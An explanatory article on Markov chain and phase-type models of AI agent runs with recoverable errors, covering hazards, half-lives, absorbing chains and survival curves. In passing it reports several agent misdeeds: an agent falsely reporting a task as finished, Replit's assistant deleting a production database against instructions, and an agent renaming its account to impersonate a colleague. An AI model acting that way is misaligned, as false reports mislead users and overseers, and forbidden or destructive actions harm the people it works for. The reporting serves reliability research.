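# Markov chain models of agent runs with recoverable errors

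## Steps, errors, failures and Markov chains

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's files. It takes an action, reads the result, and chooses the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. One attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of actions and observations, is called a run, or trajectory. A Markov chain model reduces a run to moves between a few states (the work so far is sound, something is wrong, the task is lost), with a fixed probability for each move. Engineers have long used the same kind of model for machines that break down and are repaired. For agents, the models show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer when the agent can correct some of its mistakes.

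Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, trace one such mistake by an agent looking up a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognised the problem at step 5. At step 8, after a five-step detour, it reopened Delta's site and resumed the query.

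Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, describe a run in which a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a chain of salad restaurants. The agent, running on the language model Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and kept building on that mistake. At step 43 it falsely reported that it had completed the task. Hu and colleagues then let a different model, which they had trained on examples of recovery, take over at the step where the run had gone wrong. That model noticed the mistake and repaired it. The task could therefore still be completed after step 3, and Kimi-K3's run became a failure only later.

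### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes errors from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it and it produces an error. That error may cause further errors as the computation continues, but a failure occurs only when an error reaches the boundary at which the user receives the service.

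In the flight search, the fault was whatever made the agent pick the wrong box, which nobody can observe directly (hence "hypothesized"). The error was an airport code in the browser's address bar, which the agent removed before it harmed the user. In the Sweetgreen run, the error persisted from step 3, and the failure occurred when the user received a false report.

Many errors never cause a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. One is redundancy, which designers may build in on purpose or leave in by accident. The other is the system's behaviour, since it may never use the part of the state that is wrong, or may overwrite that part in time. Both have counterparts in agent runs. A test suite that rejects a bad patch is redundancy, and a wrong figure in a notes file does no damage if no later step reads it. Of the 725 recovered errors in a dataset from Duan and colleagues,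 172 went away without any step at which the agent visibly recognised the problem. In one example, an agent already knows which of two products meets the user's requirements but keeps switching between their pages until it selects the right one.

What counts as a failure depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of a component is a fault for the larger system that contains it. If an agent clicks the wrong box, the click has failed, but for the run as a whole it is only an error. In models of agent runs, the system is the whole task, so a run can be on track, in error (something is wrong but the agent can still correct it) or failed. "Failed" is also stricter in these models than in the 2004 definitions, because a service can fail and be restored, while a failed run can never complete its task.

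The state of a run includes more than the agent's memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory from before the renaming would not change the account name back. Hu and colleagues therefore define the state of a run as everything that persists on the machine (files, application databases, the user interface). The agent sees only one screenshot of this state at a time.

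### The multiplicative baseline

The simplest calculation leaves out recovery. Suppose a task has n necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all n right is then p^n.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success first falls below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.048 | 23 steps |
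| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 693 steps |

The middle row is the usual example, which Wang and colleagues also use. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will more often than not spoil a 69-step task. If its error rate were ten times lower, it could handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the steps are independent. Suppose an agent with p = 0.99 attempts a task of 69 steps. If the errors cluster completely, so that one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the others are flawless, 99 per cent of runs contain no error. If no run ever contains more than one error, the errors are spread over 69 per cent of runs and the other 31 per cent contain none. The step-level accuracy is 99 per cent in both cases. If the steps are independent, about half of the runs contain no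 error.

The other premise is that a single error is fatal. p^n is the chance of a run with no errors, so reading it as the chance of success means counting the flight search as failed at step 3. It also treats all errors as equally serious. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to plain success rates on similar grounds, since these do not separate a harmless formatting error from a catastrophic action such as deleting files. They give the example of the software company Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An error like that may well end the task, but a misplaced airport code does not.

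Models with recoverable errors drop the assumption that one error is fatal. They also weaken the independence assumption to the Markov property, which is easier to understand after learning about hazards.

### Hazard and half-life

The hazard at a step is the chance that a run fails there, given that it has not failed earlier. Suppose 1,000 runs begin, 30 fail at step 1, and 29 of the remaining 970 fail at step 2. Fewer runs fail at step 2, but the hazard is about 0.03 at both steps.

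The chance of surviving n steps is the product of (1 − hazard) over those steps. Wang and colleagues derive this from the chain rule of probability. It holds with or without independence, because the hazard at each step is conditional on having survived the earlier ones. If the hazard stays at 1 − p, the product is p^n again. The hazard might instead rise after an early error, or fall once the agent has got past the difficult part. The hazard in the product is an average over the runs still going, and any single run may face a higher or lower one because of its own history.

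If the hazard h is constant, the half-life determines the whole success curve. The half-life is the run length at which the chance of success has fallen to one half. It equals ln 2 divided by −ln(1 − h), or roughly 0.69/h when h is small. A hazard of 0.01 gives a half-life of about 69 steps, and a hazard of 0.03 gives about 23. The chance of success falls to a quarter after two half-lives and to an eighth after three.

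If the hazard changes during a run, so does the half-life. An agent with a hazard of 0.02 per step up to step 34 and 0.01 afterwards fails in about half of its runs within the first 34 steps, but half of the remaining runs take another 69 steps to fail. Using 34 steps as the half-life throughout would greatly underestimate the share of long runs that survive.

### Transition matrices and kinds of state

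A Markov chain consists of a list of states and, for each state, the chances of where the process will be one step later. Written as rows, one under another, these chances form the transition matrix. Each row adds up to 1, because the process has to be somewhere. The baseline with p = 0.97 is already a chain of this kind, with two states:

| From | To on track | To failed |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.97 | 0.03 |
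| Failed | 0 | 1 |

Now suppose the agent makes mistakes just as often but can repair them, and assume for now that they never do lasting harm. The error rate q, the chance per step that an on-track agent enters the error state, is 0.03. The recovery rate r, the chance per step that an agent in error gets back on track, is 0.25.

| From | To on track | To in error |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.97 | 0.03 |
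| In error | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The nth power of a transition matrix gives the probabilities of moving between states in n steps. In the chain with repair, an agent that is on track now will be on track two steps later with probability 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25, or about 0.948, compared with 0.941 in the baseline. The gap is much larger by step 100, when the probability is 0.89 with repair and 0.048 in the baseline.

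A state is absorbing if the process never leaves it. "Failed" in the baseline is absorbing, as the 1 in its row shows. A state is transient if the process eventually leaves it for good. "On track" in the baseline is transient, and a run spends 1/0.03, or about 33, steps there on average. The chain with repair has neither kind of state. Its runs go back and forth for ever, and in the long run they spend 0.25/(0.25 + 0.03), or 89 per cent, of their steps on track.

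One matrix makes every error fatal and the other makes every error harmless, so neither describes a realistic agent. Wang and colleagues combine them in a three-state chain by adding a damage rate b, the chance per step that an unrepaired error becomes permanent failure. They set b at 0.05, but their values for q, r and b are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any agent. When b is above zero, the on-track and error states are both transient, even though a run may move between them many times. Every run would then eventually fail on an endless task, so success means finishing the work before that happens.

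### The Markov property

These chains are easy to compute because they have the Markov property, also called memorylessness, which means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. In the chain with repair, if r = 0.25, an agent that made its mistake one step ago and an agent that has been stuck for twenty steps both have a 0.25 chance of recovering at the next step. The chance that an error lasts ten more steps is 0.75^10, about 0.056, however old the error is.

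Whether the Markov property holds depends on how much the modeller puts into the state. In Hu and colleagues' formal description, the agent chooses each action from the instruction, the current screenshot and the history of its run, and the action then determines the next condition of the machine. If the state includes both the machine and that history, the process is Markov by construction, but no two runs ever share a state, so transition probabilities cannot be estimated from data. The labels "on track" and "in error" discard nearly all of this information. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots in view, so two runs can both be in error while only one agent can still see the screen showing its mistake. A three-state model gives both runs the same chance of recovery, and how far real agents depart from this has to be measured.

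### Work units and elapsed steps

All of these formulas contain a length, n, which can count either work units or elapsed steps. A work unit is a piece of the task that the agent must get right. An elapsed step is any step it takes, including repairs. In the flight search, entering the departure airport is one work unit, and the agent spent steps 3 to 8 without completing it. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Suppose that the hazard is 0.01 per elapsed step. A run that does the twenty operations in twenty steps then survives with probability 0.82, and one that takes eighty steps survives with probability 0.45. Plotted against elapsed steps, the two points lie on the same exponential curve. Plotted against work units, both are at twenty,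 and the gap between them looks like a difference in reliability, although the sixty extra steps cause it. Many long runs in logs are long because something went wrong in them, so a plot of success against recorded length will fall steeply even if length itself does no harm. Elapsed steps also don't measure how much a run has put at risk. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent itself.

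## The three-state chain of on-track, error and failed states

Picture three circles in a row, for on track, in error and failed. One arrow runs from on track to in error, and an agent follows it with chance q at each step. Another runs back, with chance r. An arrow from in error to failed has chance b, and no arrow leaves failed. Each circle also has an arrow to itself for the steps on which nothing changes. With the illustrative values of Wang and colleagues (q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05), the matrix is:

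| From | To on track | To in error | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 1 − q = 0.97 | q = 0.03 | 0 |
| In error | r = 0.25 | 1 − r − b = 0.70 | b = 0.05 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent in the error state leaves it with probability 0.30 per step, so an error lasts 3.3 steps on average. The agent then gets back on track with probability r/(r + b) = 0.25/0.30, or five sixths, and otherwise fails. This recovery probability is the coverage c. The chain has no direct transition from on track to failed, so the direct failure rate u is zero and every failure begins as an error that the agent could still have repaired.

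Medical statisticians used such chains long before AI agents existed. In 1951, Evelyn Fix and Jerzy Neyman applied a Markov process with fixed rates to clinical trials of breast cancer patients, according to *Neyman, Markov processes and survival analysis* (2013). *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* covers a closely related model, the illness–death model with recovery. In that model, a patient is at home, in hospital or dead, and may go in and out of hospital many times. Patients can also die at home, which corresponds to an agent's direct failure.

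Researchers who study how language models revise their own answers use a smaller chain, in which an answer is either correct or wrong. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), a model repeatedly checks and rewrites its solution. Each round has a fixed chance of correcting a wrong solution and another fixed chance of making a correct one wrong. Over many rounds, the chance of a correct solution settles at a constant. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states and calls them "a deliberate coarse-grained abstraction", since the Markov property applies only to whether the answer is correct, not to the model's reasoning. Neither chain needs a failed state, because a model can always rewrite a wrong answer. An agent that works on other people's files and accounts can't always undo its mistakes, so its chain needs the rate b.

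### Survival at 100 steps

Wang and colleagues reported that raising r from 0 to 0.25 increased the chance that the run had not failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The chance that it was on track at that point rose from about 0.05 to about 0.6. Readers can check these figures by hand.

Failed runs never return, so only the four entries that connect on track and in error matter. A two-by-two block like this has two eigenvalues, numbers that determine how fast its powers shrink. They are the solutions of

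λ² − 1.67λ + 0.6715 = 0,

where 1.67 is 0.97 + 0.70, and 0.6715 is 0.97 × 0.70 − 0.03 × 0.25. The solutions are 0.9954 and 0.6746. The chance that a run has not failed after N steps then has the form

A × 0.9954^N + B × 0.6746^N.

No run has failed at the start or after one step, because an agent needs at least one step to enter the error state and another to fail. So A + B = 1 and 0.9954A + 0.6746B = 1, which gives A = 1.014 and B = −0.014. At N = 100 the B term is negligible, so the probability that a run has not failed is 1.014 × 0.630, or 0.64.

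Without recovery, the eigenvalues are 0.97 and 0.95, and the same two conditions give 2.5 × 0.97^N − 1.5 × 0.95^N, which is 0.11 at 100 steps. The chance of being on track is 1 at the start and 0.97 after one step, which gives 0.58 at 100 steps with recovery and 0.048 without it. All four numbers match the rounded values in Wang and colleagues' paper.

The larger eigenvalue, 0.9954, is also the long-run probability that a surviving run survives the next step. An agent can fail only from the error state, so the hazard at any step is 0.05 times the share of surviving runs that are in error. That share is zero at the start, so the hazard at the first step is zero. The hazard rises to 0.0015 at the second step and 0.0025 at the third as errors build up. Within about ten steps, the share in error levels off near 9.2 per cent, and the hazard settles at 0.0046, which is 1 − 0.9954.

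Much larger chains behave the same way. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) includes the theorem for any finite chain with one absorbing state, provided that the other states can all reach one another. The mix of states among surviving runs approaches a fixed one, the quasi-stationary distribution, and from then on survival falls by the same factor at every step. A run that starts in that mix has an exactly constant hazard from the beginning, as *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) also shows. Agents usually start on track, so their survival curve has a short flat stretch before the exponential fall begins.

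### Success over work units

A run that has not failed may still have done very little of the user's work. Suppose an agent needs one step to complete a unit of work when nothing goes wrong. If it makes an error, it has to repair the error and then start the same unit again. Let s be the probability that it eventually completes the unit.

The agent can get the unit right straight away, with chance 1 − q. Or it can make an error (chance q) and repair it in time (chance c). It is then exactly where it began, and its chance of completing the unit is s again. So

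s = (1 − q) + q × c × s, and therefore s = (1 − q)/(1 − qc).

Probabilists call this a renewal argument, because the process starts over after each repair. In the running example, qc is 0.03 × 5/6, or 0.025, and s is 0.97/0.975, or 0.9949.

An agent that has just completed a unit is on track, and by the Markov property its earlier errors don't affect its chances with the next unit. The chance of completing n units is therefore s^n, where s is the chance of completing one. For 100 units that is 0.60, compared with 0.048 for an agent that can't recover. The half-life is about 135 units with recovery and 23 without.

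The chance of losing a unit for good is 1 − s = q(1 − c)/(1 − qc). When q is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the loss per unit is about q(1 − c), the effective hazard h. In the example, 3 units in 100 go wrong at some point and the agent fails to repair one in six of those errors, so h is 0.005 (the exact formula gives 0.0051). The half-life is roughly 0.69/h, so recovery lengthens it by a factor of about 1/(1 − c), which is six here.

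But s^n has the same form as p^n. As long as c is below 1 and the rates stay fixed, doubling the task length squares the chance of success, whether the agent repairs most of its errors or none. With recovery, the chance of success still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly. The table shows this effect for four recovery rates, with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05.

| Recovery rate r | Coverage c | Effective hazard q(1 − c) | Half-life in work units | Success over 100 units |
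|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 23 | 0.048 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 45 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 135 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.0025 | 269 | 0.77 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.05 doubles the half-life, but once the half-life is 135 units, doubling it takes a further increase of 0.30 in r. Since h = qb/(r + b), the effect of raising r depends on how large r already is compared with b. A small improvement in recovery therefore lengthens the half-life most, proportionally, for an agent that hardly ever recovers.

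Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r, but their example varies only r and holds q and b fixed. The formula does not support "mainly". Cutting q from 0.03 to 0.005 would have lengthened the half-life about as much as raising r from 0 to 0.25 did. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) makes a similar claim, that reliability over long tasks depends less on lowering the error rate than on catching the first error before it compounds. In the chain, halving q and halving 1 − c have practically the same effect. The better choice could depend on how hard each is to achieve, and the paper finds that agents do not recover on their own. If so, c starts near zero, where the table shows that even modest help with recovery lengthens the half-life considerably.

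The formula also bears on a well-known argument against language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the multiplicative baseline to tokens, which makes the chance of an entirely correct text shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumption that errors can't be repaired. He proposes fitting a two-state chain with recovery to data on success and length, and adds that a checker that lets the model go back and try again "changes the exponent". That is right if some errors still become permanent, as in the three-state chain. In a two-state chain the effect is larger, because the chance of being right at the end levels off as length grows (at 0.89 with the example's rates).

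In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined results that the research organisation METR had collected on research and engineering tasks. He found that an exponential decline in success rate with task length, measured by the time a human needs, fitted the data about as well as METR's own more complicated curve. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent must succeed at all of them, and that current agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

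An exponential success curve does not show whether an agent repairs its errors. An agent that makes 0.0051 errors per work unit and repairs none has the same success curve over work units as one that makes 0.03 and repairs five sixths of them. The exponential fit is evidence that the hazard is roughly constant, but that hazard could come from a low error rate or from a higher one with most of the errors repaired. Telling the two agents apart requires looking inside the runs.

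This analysis assumes that the rates stay fixed, but there are signs that they do not. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, agents corrected 84.4 per cent of failed goals within three further checks at one workload, but only 69.6 per cent at a workload about sixteen times larger. If c in the chain fell from 0.844 to 0.696, the effective hazard would nearly double.

### Three meanings of success

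"Not failed yet", "on track at the end" and "all work finished" are different events. In the running example, the first two have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.58 after 100 steps, and the third has a probability of 0.60 for 100 work units. These probabilities are close, but they can differ more for other values of r and b, as the table shows for q = 0.03 and a task of 100 work units.

| Rates | Not failed after 100 steps | On track after 100 steps | All units finished within 100 steps | All units finished, no step limit |
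|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25, b = 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.048 | 0.60 |
| r = 0, b = 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| r = 0.25, b = 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.048 | 1 |
| r = 0, b = 0 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

"Not failed yet" means that the task can still succeed. It is the right quantity for deciding whether to continue a run, but it includes runs that are currently in error and runs that have done hardly any work. "On track at the end" excludes runs in error. Avižienis and colleagues make a related distinction between reliability, the continuity of correct service, and availability, the readiness for it. A machine that breaks down often but returns to service quickly can have high availability and low reliability. Similarly, an agent that is on track at step 100 may have been in error several times before and may still have work left.

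The agent's chance of finishing depends on its step limit. If it has 100 steps for 100 units, a single error keeps it from finishing, even if it recovers, so the column for 100 steps has the same value in every row. In the example, each repaired error adds about 4.3 steps, one for the attempt that went wrong and 3.3 in the error state. A successful run of 100 units contains 2.6 repaired errors on average, so it takes about 111 steps. The chance of finishing is 0.32 with a limit of 110 steps, 0.52 with a limit of 120, and 0.60 without a limit.

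*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) formally defines this third meaning. It models an agent's run as a chain with two absorbing states, task success and fatal failure, and defines "d-step reliability" as the chance that the run reaches success within d steps. Applying this definition to the example requires a chain that counts the finished units, with an on-track state and an error state for each unit, or about two hundred states in all.

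Real repairs can take far more than 4.3 steps. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 agent calls per complete recovery, counting failed attempts, and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415. If each repair in the example took 21 steps, a limit of 120 steps would not leave room for even one.

Successful runs can also contain errors. In the example, only 8 per cent of successful 100-unit runs contain no error, since the share is (1 − qc)^100. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports a hand classification of command-line agents' successful runs on 36 tasks. In 39 to 44 per cent of these runs, depending on the agent's training, an error occurred and the agent then diagnosed and repaired it. Estimating q from failed runs alone would miss all of these errors.

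### Hard cases for the definitions

It is better to judge whether a run is in error by what is wrong now than by whether harm eventually follows. Some errors turn out not to matter, such as a wrong figure in a notes file that no later step reads. If only harmful errors counted, the run's state at step 10 could depend on what happens at step 50, but the present state of a Markov chain can't depend on the future. The run is therefore in error when the agent writes the wrong figure, and it is back on track once the figure can no longer do any harm, whether or not the agent ever noticed.

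Whether harmless errors are counted hardly changes the forecast of success. Suppose that half of all errors in the running example are harmless. If they count as errors, q is 0.03, c is 5/6 and the effective hazard is 0.005. If they don't, q falls to 0.015 and the agent repairs two thirds of the remaining errors, so the effective hazard is 0.015 × 1/3, which is again 0.005. The recovery rate, however, falls from 83 to 67 per cent for the same agent. Recovery rates for different agents are therefore comparable only if both counts include the same kinds of error.

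Harmless errors can also make the end of a run hard to classify. If the agent finishes with the wrong figure still in a file that somebody might read, the run ends in the error state even though the user got what they asked for. Of the 96 runs that Wang and colleagues' annotator recorded, one had a correct final answer but a faulty procedure. Wang and colleagues kept that run in their records but left it out of the outcome statistics.

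An agent can also recover by luck. The agent that kept switching between two product pages until it picked the right one showed no sign of having understood its error. This still counts as a recovery in the chain, because r is the chance of getting back on track by any means. But if the mistaken belief that led the agent to the wrong page is still in its context, it may go back there, so its chances are worse than those of an agent that never went wrong. "On track" therefore has to mean that the work is sound and that the run's prospects are no worse than if the error had never happened.

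*SecondChance* reports that, on one set of function-calling tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected an error later undid the correction. Even when the researchers' software made the correction for the agent, 20 of 180 runs undid it at least once. These counts don't refute the chain on their own, because an agent with q = 0.03 makes at least one new error within five steps in 14 per cent of cases. The chain would be wrong if agents spoiled repaired work more often per step than work that had been sound all along.

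The hardest case is an agent that gets stuck, like the one that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner's answer. It was in the error state the whole time but had not failed, because it could still have changed the account name back and asked the right person. With the example's rates, the chance of an error lasting 81 steps is 0.70^81, or about three in ten trillion, so a single error state with those rates can't describe such a run. Wang and colleagues treat such loops as an error state that the agent rarely leaves, which means r and b are both close to zero. A chain could also have separate states for errors the agent has noticed and those it has not.

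The bottom row of the table above is the extreme case, with r and b both zero. After 100 steps, the chance of not having failed is 1 and the chance of having finished is 0.048. A monitoring system that reported only the first number would show a perfect record for an agent that almost always gets stuck. A step limit makes stuck runs fail, but not with a fixed chance per step. The limit has no effect on a stuck run until the run reaches it, and then the run is certain to fail.

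## Absorption times and phase-type distributions

A chain that counts the finished units of a 100-unit task has about two hundred states, too many to solve by hand, but the same few matrix formulas work for every finite chain. The modeller lists the transient states, which may be as coarse as "on track" and "in error" or as fine as "working on unit 37 with an unnoticed mistake", and adds two absorbing states, success and failure. The transition probabilities out of the transient states form two blocks. Q holds the probabilities of moving between transient states, and R holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one.

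The running example has no success end yet. The simplest way to add one is to let an on-track agent finish the task with a fixed chance per step, here 0.01:

| From | To on track | To in error | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| In error | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.05 |

Q is the pair of columns headed "on track" and "in error", and R is the other pair.

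### The fundamental matrix

A run that starts on track is there for its first step. It is there for the second with chance 0.96, for the third with the chance given by Q², and so on. Adding up these chances gives the number of steps that the run spends on track on average before it ends. The same sum for every pair of states is

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum is finite because every run ends sooner or later. N is the fundamental matrix, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* credits to the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, in their 1960 book on finite Markov chains.

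In the example, I − Q has the rows (0.04, −0.03) and (−0.25, 0.30), and its determinant is 0.04 × 0.30 − 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0045. Inverting it gives:

| Start | Steps on track | Steps in error | Ends in success | Ends in failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 66.7 | 6.7 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| In error | 55.6 | 8.9 | 0.556 | 0.444 |

The two columns of steps are N, and the two columns of endings are the product of N and R. A run that starts on track spends an average of 66.7 steps on track, each with a 0.01 chance of finishing the task, so it succeeds with probability 0.667. It also spends an average of 6.7 steps in error, each with a 0.05 chance of failing, so it fails with probability 0.333. A run that starts in error succeeds with probability 0.556, which is 0.667 times the coverage of five sixths.

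The success probability of 0.667 is higher than the 0.60 for a task of exactly 100 units, mainly because a fixed chance of finishing makes the task length random. Tasks in this chain average 97 units, but many are much shorter. A task of exactly 97 units would succeed with probability 0.61. With random lengths, the short tasks raise the average success probability more than the long ones lower it.

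N can also be used to estimate the effect of a small change in one rate without recalculating the whole chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives the rule by expanding the inverse. The gain is approximately the number of visits to the state whose row changes, times the probability moved, times the difference in the chance of success between the state it moves to and the state it leaves. Taking one percentage point off q moves 0.01 from "in error" to "on track" in the on-track row, for a gain of 66.7 × 0.01 × (0.667 − 0.556), or 0.074. Adding a point to r gains only 0.0074, because the run visits the error state a tenth as often. Taking a point off b gains 0.037, five times as much as the point on r, because it moves probability from failure, where the chance of success is zero, to the error state, where it is 0.556. (The exact gains for q, r and b are 0.083, 0.0072 and 0.041.) However,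 a point is a third of q but a twenty-fifth of r, so it may be much harder to take a point off q than to add one to r.

Absorbing chains entered software engineering with Roger Cheung's *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (1980). Cheung observed that a program with known errors can still be reliable for users whose requests don't run the defective parts. A program's reliability therefore depends on the reliability of its components and how often the user's task runs each one. The states in such a chain are the program's modules, and each module has its own probability of failing each time it runs.

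Suppose an agent edits code and then tests it, 98 per cent of edits and 99 per cent of test runs do no lasting harm, and 60 per cent of those harmless test runs send the agent back to editing. N then gives 2.4 edits and 2.3 test runs on average, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.93. On a harder task, where the tests send it back 80 per cent of the time but edits and test runs are as reliable as before, the agent makes 4.5 edits on average and succeeds with probability 0.87.

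A run succeeds at step t + 1 if it is on track after t steps and finishes on the next one. Adding these chances over the first d steps gives the matrix (I − Q^d) × N × R. Its entry in the row for the starting state and the column for success is the chance of success within d steps. In the example, an agent that starts on track succeeds within 10 steps with probability 0.09, within 50 steps with 0.34, within 100 with 0.50 and within 200 with 0.63. The gap between this probability and its limit of 0.667 shrinks by about 1.4 per cent per step and takes about 300 steps to fall to 0.01.

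*Measuring the Unmeasurable* computes the same quantities for seven agent designs, using transition matrices derived from published summaries of how such systems fail. The probability of eventual success ranges from 0.06 to 0.45, and all seven chains come within 0.01 of their limit in three to nine steps. These chains illustrate the method but provide little evidence about real agents, whose runs often last far longer. Estimating Q and R from logs is a separate problem.

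### Phase-type distributions

The number of steps that a finite chain takes to reach an absorbing state has a phase-type distribution, and each transient state is a "phase". Marcel Neuts gave the general definition in 1975, although engineers had been splitting waiting times into stages since the early twentieth century. Let α be the row of starting probabilities. Then the chance that the run is still going after n steps is

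α × Q^n × **1**,

where **1** is a column of ones that adds up the transient states. The chance that it ends exactly at step n is α × Q^(n−1) × t, where t lists each phase's chance of ending the run, as Greeuw sets out in *On the relation between matrix-geometric and discrete phase-type distributions*. The mean is α × N × **1**.

If the running example has no success end, every run eventually fails. N then gives an average of 200 steps on track and 20 in error for a run that starts on track, or 220 steps in total. The renewal argument gives the same numbers. An agent that repairs five errors in six makes six errors on average, the last of them permanent, with an average of 33.3 on-track steps before each error and 3.3 steps in error after it.

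According to *Multivariate Phase-Type Distributions*, phase-type distributions can approximate the distribution of any nonnegative random quantity. Maier's *The Algebraic Construction of Phase-Type Distributions* gives an algorithm that builds a suitable chain from a phase-type distribution alone. A chain's fit to the recorded failure times is therefore weak evidence that its phases correspond to anything in the agent.

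The distribution of failure times does not determine whether an agent can repair its errors. In the running example, the agent's chance of not having failed after n steps is 1.014 × 0.9954^n − 0.014 × 0.6746^n. Consider a second agent that never repairs an error. It enters the error state with chance 0.0046 per step, and each error becomes permanent with chance 0.325 per step. Its chain has the same two eigenvalues, and it too cannot fail at the first step, so its survival curve is identical at every n. The previous section showed that two such agents can also share a success curve over work units.

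### Sequences, branches and loops

Small chains are built as sequences, branches or loops, and each structure affects the shape of the survival curve. In a sequence, the run passes through one phase after another, and the total time is a sum of geometric times, each of which is the wait for an event with a fixed chance per step. In a branch, the run takes one of several routes at the start and stays on it. In a loop, the run can return to an earlier phase, as a recovering agent does. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) notes that sums and finite mixtures of phase-type distributions are also phase-type. In the matrix it gives for a sum, the two chains' blocks are on the diagonal, and the exits of the first chain lead into the start of the second. The total time for a long task made of phase-type stages is therefore also phase-type, however complicated each stage is.

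All four chains in the table last 220 steps on average.

| Chain | Still going after 20 steps | After 220 steps | After 660 steps | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.049 | constant at 0.0045 |
| Loop (the running example) | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.048 | rises from 0 to 0.0046 within about ten steps |
| Three equal phases in sequence | 0.998 | 0.42 | 0.006 | rises slowly from 0 towards 0.014 |
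| Branch: half the runs average 40 steps, half 400 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.096 | falls from 0.014 to 0.0025 |

The loop's absorption times are distributed almost like those of a single phase, although the agent goes back and forth six times. Each return to the on-track state erases the effect of earlier errors, so the absorption time behaves like one long wait for an error that the agent fails to repair. In the sequence, three events must occur before a run fails, so fewer short runs fail than with a single phase, but more long runs do. The branch loses a fifth of its runs early, but twice as many of its runs survive to the end as with the single phase.

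An agent that never recovers goes through two phases, on track and then in error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that in agents that make long series of decisions, the first error tends to come early and accuracy per step never recovers after it, so errors "behave as absorbing states". The lack of recovery is what matters for the shape of the chain, since it puts r near zero. A constant error rate would produce early first errors anyway. With q = 0.03, half of all runs make their first error within 23 steps, however long the task is.

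### The geometric tail

The survival curves of the loop and the single phase both end up as straight lines on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem on quasi-stationary distributions predicts. Its full conditions are that the chain has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that every transient state can reach every other, that the run can fail from at least one of them, and that the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period (any state in which a run can stay put rules that out). Under these conditions, the chance of not having failed after n steps approaches

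A × λ^n,

where λ, the dominant eigenvalue, is the largest eigenvalue of Q and lies between 0 and 1.

Q^n is a sum of terms, each of which shrinks with the nth power of one eigenvalue. When the states all communicate, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that one eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than all the others and belongs to a mix of states in which every share is positive. The other terms die out faster, leaving that mix, which is the quasi-stationary distribution.

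A depends on the state in which the run begins, but λ does not. In the running example, A is 1.014 for a run that starts on track and 0.858 for one that starts in error. After 100 steps, 64 per cent of the runs that started on track and 54 per cent of those that started in error have not yet failed. Both groups then halve every 150 steps, so starting in error removes a fixed share of runs but does not make the rest fail faster.

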